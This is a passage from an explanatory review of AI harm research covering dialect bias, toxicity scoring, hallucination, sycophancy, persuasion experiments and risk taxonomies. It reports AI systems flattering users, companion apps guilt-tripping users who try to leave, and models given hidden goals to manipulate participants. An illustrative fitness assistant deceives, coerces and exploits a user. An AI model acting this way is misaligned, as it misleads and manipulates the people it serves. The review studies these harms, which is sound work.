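All these tests give the model a name or another fairly clear sign of identity. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used only the way a person writes. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They placed a tweet in prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability of next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They repeated this with the tweet rewritten in standard English, for example changing "I be so happy" to "I am so happy".

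Across 12 models, including GPT-4, the adjectives most associated with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded in psychology experiments since the 1930s. When asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. In invented trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models favored conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. No court would decide a case like this, so the figures show an association and cannot predict real verdicts.

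Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on other dialects and on deliberately garbled text, and found that a general tendency to mark down informal or unusual English could not adequately account for the results. They also found that GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, showed more favourable open stereotypes than GPT-3, but that its hidden stereotypes were not significantly different. They argue that this is because people recognise open racism and remove it, but few think to look for prejudice against a dialect.

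Dialect bias persists in some newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but only one was in standard English. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard English tweets got better ratings, though the differences were mostly small to moderate. The differences grew when the models rated both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference relative to how much the differences vary) rose by 52%.

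Recruiters often compare candidates, so tests that present one text at a time may underestimate the bias. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on one applicant at a time and changed only names, which limits what their result can establish. Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training a Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. This reduced the average difference for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but had mixed effects when it compared them.

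### Scoring toxicity

To measure toxicity, researchers usually give a model the beginnings of many sentences, let it continue each one several times, and score the results with a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. A simple average would hide rare but vicious outputs. Gehman and colleagues therefore used expected maximum toxicity, which takes the worst score for each prompt and averages those. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual test, writes it as a formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

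Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σₚ maxᵢ t(p, i)

N is the number of prompts, and t(p, i) is the toxicity score, between 0 and 1, of sample i for prompt p. For example, suppose one prompt's three samples score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and another's score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the worst scores, 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5, while the average of all six scores is 0.25. A related measure, the probability of toxicity, is the share of prompts with at least one sample that scores 0.5 or more, which is one half in this example.

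Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts taken from the web. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged across prompts, was 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.52 for non-toxic ones. Half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. These figures describe a base model from 2020, before developers routinely trained models to refuse to produce toxic text or to soften it.

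The measure rises with the number of samples, so scores are comparable only when that number is the same. Without any prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.44 with 25 samples and 0.65 with 100. A classifier's score estimates how likely people are to consider a text toxic, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

### Why removing toxicity can worsen bias

The classifier's bias against text by marginalised groups comes from its human-labelled training examples. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, identify two sources. Many abusive comments are about minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in text that annotators correctly label as toxic. Annotators who don't know African American English also sometimes label harmless sentences in it as toxic. A classifier trained on these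 labels learns to treat the words and the dialect themselves as signs of toxicity.

Xu and colleagues measured how methods that rely on such labels affect a language model's perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. One method of reducing toxicity in GPT-2 multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. At the strongest setting of another method, perplexity was almost 400 times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English, compared with about three times as high in the original model. Human raters also found that the altered models continued text in African American English less well, often changing the subject.

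In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind found the same conflict when they filtered their own model's training data. Their strictest filter cut the probability of toxicity on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.17, and filtering the outputs as well brought it down to 0.01. But the strictest data filter kept only 22% of the documents, although just 0.6% of the original collection counted as toxic at the usual threshold. Nearly all the documents it removed were therefore below that threshold. The resulting models were worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

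Beyond a certain point, the loss may not even make the model much safer. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the outputs and found that reducing toxicity did help overall. After strong measures, however, people often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still scored as highly toxic. A developer who kept lowering the score would increasingly be removing harmless text, which would hurt the groups that the classifier wrongly flags most often.

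Newer models rely more on post-training, which can create a similar conflict. Haq and Saldías gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They almost never refused when the instruction was instead written in African American English or Singaporean English, but their answers contained more negative content, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training made the models react to explicit words for identity. Their dialect prompts were short and artificial, with openings such as "Yo, I'ma need some help", so real speakers of these dialects might get different results.

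### What the benchmarks overlook

Better classifiers would solve only part of the problem, because a text is often harmful only in a particular setting. Rauh and colleagues propose that benchmark designers specify six things: the harm; whether it concerns representation, allocation or capability; whether it appears in one output or across many; the context; who is harmed; and which groups to compare.

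Most of the 17 benchmarks examined use short texts, which can be misleading without context. For example, "They should all be killed" sounds like a call for murder, unless the previous sentence is about computer experiments with a bug. Many benchmarks also test a model with no application in mind, although a sentence that is acceptable in a summary of a news story may be unacceptable from a customer service chatbot.

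The victim may be the person a text describes, the person who reads it, a person in whose name the model writes, or society as a whole. In all but three of the benchmarks, the victims include the people described. But the designers of Perspective API, which many of these tests use, trained it on reactions to online comments and intended it to protect readers. They also had to weigh commenters' freedom of speech, which does not apply to a machine. A reclaimed slur that is friendly between members of a group may be offensive from a chatbot, which cannot belong to the group.

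Comparisons between groups can also mislead. A researcher might compare the probabilities a model assigns to "gay marriage" and "straight marriage", but people rarely write "straight marriage" because they take the "straight" for granted. A difference between the two probabilities would mostly reflect that writing habit.

All 17 benchmarks were in English, and only four measured harm in individual outputs. Later work has filled some of the gaps. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* covers other languages, and the 2026 hiring studies examine opportunities, although nobody in them gained or lost a job. Rauh and colleagues considered other characteristics, including how hidden a harm is, but did not include them in their six. The dialect studies are a good argument for adding how hidden a harm is, since a model can pass a test that names African Americans and still treat a person worse because of how they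 write.

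## How do falsehood and manipulation arise, and how are they measured?

A language model usually produces a falsehood by guessing. Manipulation depends on how a statement influences the listener, so it can consist entirely of true sentences. The 2022 taxonomy lists falsehood and manipulation in separate areas, and researchers mostly test for them separately, although methods that make a model more persuasive often make it less accurate.

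### Why predicting text does not separate true from false

Pre-training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so a model can pick up conspiracy theories from the web the same way it picks up facts. Cleaner data would help, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-trained base model would still produce falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from were true.

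Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. Any language model can double as a judge of this kind if it accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must also write badly:

Share of false output ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − V/E − δ

The judge's test is half true statements and half random errors. V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pre-training keeps it small.

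A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If the birthday is missing from the training data, the model can't infer it from any pattern, so it judges dates no better than chance and gets about half of them wrong. Doubling that rate gives an error rate near one, which means nearly every such birthday the model states will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

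They also derive a rough forecast. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that when many facts appear only once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many more.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be useless at predicting text. Hallucination can also have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

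Some experimental evidence supports the idea that checking is easier than writing. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports a test of six mostly small and older models on concepts that do not exist. The models wrongly answered yes in 16.2% of cases when asked whether such a concept existed, but made something up in 33.4% when asked what it meant.

### Why models guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have a reason to train models that always guess.

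They propose telling the model, in each question, how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero. For a model with probability p of being right:

Expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.2 points and should answer. Right-or-wrong marking is the same rule with a threshold of zero, so a model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 points from guessing.

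The argument about marking rests on incentives, not on an experiment, and the remedy works only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) casts doubt on whether models can. The researchers gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the option to abstain. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra did so 63% of the time. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, which should have made abstaining much more attractive, the models abstained only about five percentage points more often on average. How often a model abstained seems to depend mostly on its general tendency to do so, and little on whether a correct answer was available.

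### Factual error rates in 2026

No single figure describes how often current models are wrong. A test can count how many questions a model answers correctly, or it can look only at the questions the model fails to answer correctly and count how often it guesses:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses the reverse measure, the share of these cases in which the model abstains. Two of the three leading models in its comparison guessed the answer to almost every such question.

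On a live ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low hallucination rate doesn't imply high accuracy. For example, a model that answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest makes 21 false statements. A model that answers only 50 correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4% makes two, because the rate applies only to the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. The second model may be safer for someone asking about a dose of painkillers.

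Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so in Kalai and colleagues' terms the confidence threshold is 0.5. That threshold may suit a quiz, but a medical assistant should be much more than 50% confident before it recommends a dose.

Models rank differently again on everyday questions. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models repeatedly on easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 85.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 73.7%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the score counts only the questions a model gets right every time. One wrong answer fails a question, so 92.4% does not mean that 7.6% of the model's answers are false.

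### Five kinds of influence

A person can be misled without hearing anything false. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five ways of influencing what people believe or do. For example, if a woman tells her fitness assistant that her knee hurts and she wants to cancel her subscription, the assistant could use any of the five to try to keep her subscribed.

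| Kind of influence | How it works | The assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Appeals to reasoning by giving reasons | It explains why swimming would strain the knee less, and cites its evidence |
| Manipulation | Bypasses reasoning, for example by using a bias or an insecurity | It asks whether she wants to look good on her next date |
| Deception | Aims to create a false belief | It tells her that a doctor has checked her data and found the knee healthy, which is untrue |
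| Coercion | Leaves no acceptable alternative | It threatens to send her photographs to her colleagues |
| Exploitation | Takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances | It knows that she panics about her weight late at night, and offers her an expensive plan then |

The replies were easy to sort because they were invented to fit the categories, but the categories still overlap. The late-night offer is also manipulative because it uses her anxiety. Many philosophers regard deception as a special case of manipulation, and Gabriel and colleagues don't claim that their categories exclude each other.

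Other replies are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant tells her that most people who stop training lose their fitness within weeks. If that is true and the assistant also mentions the danger of training on an injured knee, this is rational persuasion. If it made up the claim, it is deceiving her. If the claim is true but the assistant doesn't mention the danger because its goal is to retain subscribers, Gabriel and colleagues would call this manipulation through selective transparency. The claim is worded the same way in all three cases, so a tester can't classify it from the transcript alone and also needs to know about the knee, the evidence and the assistant's goal.

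People deceive on purpose, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Gabriel and colleagues do not require that the machine or its developers plan the manipulation, because it can also result from a badly specified goal or from a design meant to keep people talking.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to be getting worse while some kinds of falsehood become rarer. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that found almost no invented references from the newest models but more sycophancy than before.

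An assistant can flatter users even while contradicting them, for example by telling a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models of the time and found that they approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models found the writer not at fault in 51% of them. This measures disagreement with the forum's verdict, and an ordinary reader would probably disagree with it sometimes too.

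Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. Participants still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on users' ratings will therefore tend to reinforce sycophancy. The experiment measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it is unknown how many people went on to apologise.

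### Human-like design and dependence

Designers give systems names, voices and "typing" icons, which encourage people to think of the systems as human. Some of the human manner also comes from the training data. Gabriel and colleagues cite an analysis which found that about a fifth of the dialogues in common datasets mentioned things that would make a machine sound human, such as crying at a film.

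Users who become attached to a companion chatbot may find it hard to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user describes a companion that kept asking her to reassure it of her love. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and descriptions of physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. Such messages can be manipulative while containing few factual errors.

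Evidence on emotional dependence is more mixed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people used text or voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. The 981 participants talked to GPT-4o for only five minutes a day, and nobody had instructed it to act as a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) treats the trial as evidence that people can slide into emotional reliance through routine use.

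By contrast, a smaller trial reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Daily use is therefore poor evidence of harm unless researchers also look at what the habit replaces.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But users chose for themselves whether to keep using a companion, and those who were already withdrawing from others may have been more likely to continue. The researchers corrected statistically for the many users who dropped out, but this helps only to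 the extent that they modeled dropout correctly.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing questionnaires on AI dependence did not closely match young adults' own accounts of their dependence. A study can therefore find dependence, or fail to find it, because of the questionnaire it uses.

### Experiments on political persuasion

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final agreement between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

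Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which fits poorly with the 2022 taxonomy's entry on "targeted manipulation".

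Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points. In that combination, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

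The results do not show that lies persuade better than facts. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than their truth. A model that has to produce more and more facts may run out of those it knows and start to guess. The experiments did not test this explanation, but it fits the account by Kalai and colleagues.

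In later experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The AI was still more persuasive, by 4.6 points. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants found this slower AI more human-like but less persuasive, so seeming human cannot explain the AI's advantage.

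The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants were bad at spotting the false ones. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had made things up (0.05). This influence does not fit easily into Gabriel and colleagues' scheme. Offering evidence is characteristic of rational persuasion, but few people can weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes, and people who can't check the evidence are partly taking it on trust.

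The effect extended to behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

### Measuring manipulation separately

The political experiments measure whether people change their minds, but not whether the method was fair. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) look at both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They call damage to a person's ability to reason "process harm", which occurs even if the attempt to manipulate them fails. "Outcome harm" occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person is worse off.

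Nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India used the model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt. Others talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information on cards.

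In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for one, compared with 8.8% when they had not. But how often participants changed their minds did not differ significantly between the two versions of the model. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, and disparaging other groups with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

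A developer who only counts manipulative phrases could remove many of them without reducing the model's influence. Measuring only changes in belief doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones. Effects were largest in finance and smallest in health, and Indian participants often responded differently from British and American ones, so a reassuring result for one subject or country is weak evidence about another.

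### How long the effects last

In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 study, among the people reached again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

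The change in belief is real, since people who were only being polite to the researchers would hardly keep it up for months. But most of it fades, at least after a single conversation of about 14 minutes. People use assistants every day, and these experiments cannot settle whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether users would learn to discount them. Participants were also paid, so they had a reason to sit through a conversation they might not have sought out themselves. How such effects combine across a whole population is a separate question.

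### Where taxonomies put manipulation

Taxonomies classify manipulation differently because it can originate with different people or with no one in particular. The 2022 taxonomy lists it under both malicious uses and human-computer interaction. Gabriel and colleagues discuss it in chapters on safety, malicious uses and influence. Others treat it as a harm to autonomy, and some researchers have proposed that European law recognise "harm to one's autonomy" and "harm to one's time".

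How a taxonomy classifies manipulation affects what a company tests and whom it holds responsible. If manipulation is classed as misuse, the user is responsible, and the obvious test is whether the model refuses to write a scam. A companion app that makes people feel guilty about leaving would pass that test, since nobody asked it to do so. If manipulation is classed as a human-computer interaction risk, the same app has a design fault for the developer to repair. But tests for such faults can miss scammers, and Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns. If manipulation is classed as a safety risk, the concern is that a system may manipulate people to reach its own goal. Developers then need to examine its training incentives, because a model that learns from human approval may be rewarded for misleading the people who give it.

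If manipulation is a harm to autonomy, an app that uses guilt to try to stop a user from leaving wrongs that user even if they close it at once. The EU's prohibition, by contrast, applies only if manipulation causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

Sycophancy fits poorly into almost any risk category. It need not involve an attacker, a hidden goal or a false statement, and the user enjoys it. One could classify it as overreliance, but the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiment would fall partly on the friend or relative who never gets an apology, and who may never have used the assistant. A taxonomy would be more informative if it separately recorded who gains from the influence, how it works and who is worse off, even if that made it longer.

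## How far do the existing taxonomies agree?

Published taxonomies agree fairly well on the broad areas of concern but much less on the particular risks within them. The best evidence comes from the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in *Patterns* in March 2026. About three quarters of the frameworks they compared include some risk to society, the economy or the environment, but none of their 24 narrower categories appears in more than 63% of the frameworks.

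### Building a common list

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that set out to classify AI risks across several sectors. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. Together with references, citations and expert suggestions, the search gave 17,288 records. Two people screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions and ranked the likely candidates first. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, once other conditions were also met, and did not screen the remaining 9,343. This method could miss relevant documents. The software's first model ranked one of four papers already known to be important several thousand places down the list, so the team switched to another model, which found it almost at once.

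Of the 91 documents read in full, 43 were kept. Later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks. The search excluded documents in languages other than English and taxonomies for a single sector, so it doesn't show whether lists written in Chinese or for medicine, for example, follow the same pattern.

To combine the frameworks, the team used "best-fit framework synthesis", a method from health research. It works as follows:

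1. Copy each risk from its source in the original wording.
2. Choose the existing taxonomy that suits the purpose best.
3. Try to sort a sample of the risks into its categories.
4. Look for common themes among the risks that don't fit, and add, split, merge or reword categories to make room for them.
5. Repeat with more risks until the categories cover all the relevant ones.

Slattery and colleagues started with the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues because its categories were among the most comprehensive and it was one of the most cited works in their review. Starting from an existing taxonomy is faster than building categories from nothing, but they acknowledge that it becomes a "lens" for everything else.

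### What the 2022 taxonomy lacked

The supplementary notes describe three rounds of revision. In the first, one author tried to sort 100 risks. Most of the ones that didn't fit concerned AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, attacks on AI systems, or developers or governments that compete recklessly or fail to regulate. The team added a seventh domain for safety and failures, and new subdomains elsewhere.

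After sorting another 100 risks, the team reworded the categories that applied only to systems producing text. They also moved lethal autonomous weapons, briefly a separate category, into the category for weapons. After sorting the remaining 577, they separated AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, because a person can also misuse a capability. This brought the total to 23 subdomains. The team later added a 24th for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other.

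The table compares the result with the 2022 taxonomy. The percentages are the share of frameworks that include each risk.

| Domain | Subdomains with an entry in the 2022 taxonomy | Subdomains without one |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); exposure to toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) | None |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy (56%) | Security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) |
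| Misinformation | False or misleading information (37%) | Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality (16%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) | None |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%) | Loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
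| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); inequality and worse jobs (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); environmental harm (38%) | Competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | None | AI pursuing its own goals (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) |

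Eleven of the repository's 24 subdomains have no entry in the 2022 taxonomy. Some of these gaps were deliberate, since Weidinger and colleagues excluded superintelligence. The 2022 taxonomy had entries for stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender and for norms that exclude people, but neither has its own subdomain in the repository, so anyone who uses the repository as a checklist is less likely to think of them.

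### Sorting the same risks by cause

Some frameworks classified risks by how they come about, and these did not fit into a list of domains. Slattery and colleagues therefore built a separate causal scheme. They started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which distinguishes eight ways for AI to become dangerous, and ended up with three questions:

- **Entity:** Does the risk result from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system?
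- **Intent:** Is it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** Does it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also allows the answer "Other". The team first used "actor" instead of "entity", but changed it after an expert objected that guns are not actors, even though people kill with them.

Suppose someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The causal scheme classifies this risk as caused by a human, intentionally, after deployment. The domain scheme puts it under disinformation, a subdomain of malicious actors and misuse. It would also fit under misinformation, but the coders had to choose the most relevant subdomain.

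If the model instead invents the same story while answering an innocent question, the entity becomes AI and the intent becomes unintentional, but the domain also changes, to misinformation. The two schemes are less independent than they look because the domain scheme includes an area from the 2022 taxonomy that is defined by the user's intention. For some risks, then, the domain already implies part of the causal classification.

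### How much the frameworks overlap

The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, the narrowest cover one, and the broadest covers 20. The 2022 taxonomy covers 13. Only five frameworks include multi-agent risks, all from 2024 or 2025, so the absence of these risks elsewhere is partly due to the age of the other frameworks.

The median probably understates how much the frameworks have in common, because the coders could put each risk in only one subdomain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the core repository team, gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, which could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. A framework with a few broad entries will be counted as covering only a few subdomains, even if its text discusses many more.

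Other features of the data exaggerate the agreement. The 74 frameworks include the 2021 and 2022 versions of the DeepMind taxonomy and a 2023 paper by an overlapping group, so these three are hardly independent. Because of overlaps like this, many of the 1,725 entries describe the same dangers.

Of the risks in the database, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest span both periods or have no clear timing. These are shares of listed entries, so they don't show when most harm occurs. They also give more weight to frameworks that divide risks finely. According to *Repository Update* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, the first 43 frameworks supplied about 770 entries, an average of 18 each, while nine added in April 2025 supplied about 600, an average of 67 each.

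Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could distract from dangers during development. The 2022 taxonomy, for example, covers only the operation of models.

Frameworks that list the same risk may also attribute it to different causes. They are fairly consistent about fraud, where 81% of entries attribute the risk to humans, and about false information, where 87% attribute it to AI. But 35% of entries on the concentration of power present it as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as neither or unclear. Intent matters to regulators, who can forbid a company's attempts to control a market but may find no misconduct to forbid if power concentrates because only a few companies can afford the computers.

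All these figures depend on the coders' judgement. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether people outside the team would classify new risks the same way. Coders may find it hard to agree when using the domain scheme, because its categories overlap.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that, on the related task of classifying AI incidents, a language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is reassuring only if the experts often agree, and reports of real events may be easier to classify than one-line descriptions of possible events.

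The fourth and latest version of the repository, from December 2025, added nine frameworks, including a taxonomy for robots and the study of failure modes by Li and colleagues. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's August 2026 index of the website lists no later version.

### One name for two risks, two names for one

Slattery and colleagues find that writing about AI risks sometimes uses the same name for different things and different names for the same thing. Psychologists call these the "jingle" and "jangle" fallacies, respectively.

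Their example of a jingle is "privacy". The repository puts leaks of personal data under privacy and security, and government surveillance under malicious actors. Counting the frameworks with a heading called "privacy" would therefore overstate how much they agree.

The term "toxic" has the same problem. Perspective API, the tool behind many toxicity tests, measures rudeness, while the repository's category of toxic content also includes unsafe advice and encouragement of illegal acts. A model that politely explains how to commit a crime could do well on the test even though its answer belongs in the category.

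Taxonomies seem to agree less than they do when they give the same risk different names (a jangle). Weidinger and colleagues wrote of "toxic language" in 2021 and "hate speech and offensive language" in 2022, and the repository team used "offensive content" in a draft. The three names refer to much the same risk, but anyone counting headings would count them as three.

Even the repository's numbering differs between the paper and the website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*. Category 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud on the website, so it is safer to cite a category by name.

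### Two lists with little in common

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) starts from what happens to people. "Sociotechnical" means that the harm comes from a technology together with the society that uses it. The taxonomy has five kinds of harm. Two are the representational and allocative harms that researchers on bias distinguish, and the other three are:

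- **Quality-of-service harm** occurs when a system works worse for some people, who then have to make more effort or go without.
- **Interpersonal harm** damages relations between people, for example through harassment or invasions of privacy.
- **Social system harm** affects whole societies, for example through damage to politics or the environment.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups risks by how a disaster could happen. People may use AI maliciously, competitors may race each other into unsafe decisions, organisations may cause accidents, or people may lose control of an AI system.

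Slattery and colleagues place the risks from Shelby and colleagues' list in ten of their 24 subdomains and those from Hendrycks and colleagues' list in six. The lists share only two subdomains, one covering disinformation and surveillance and the other the concentration of power. Random selections of ten and six subdomains would share 10 × 6 / 24 = 2.5 on average, so the actual overlap is no greater than chance. Together the lists miss ten subdomains, including lack of capability or robustness, which more than half of all frameworks cover.

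People who worry about present injustice and people who worry about future catastrophe share some concerns. Both have reason to object when a government uses AI to watch its critics, because this harms the critics now and the government could also use AI to make its rule permanent.

### Do present and extreme risks belong in one list?

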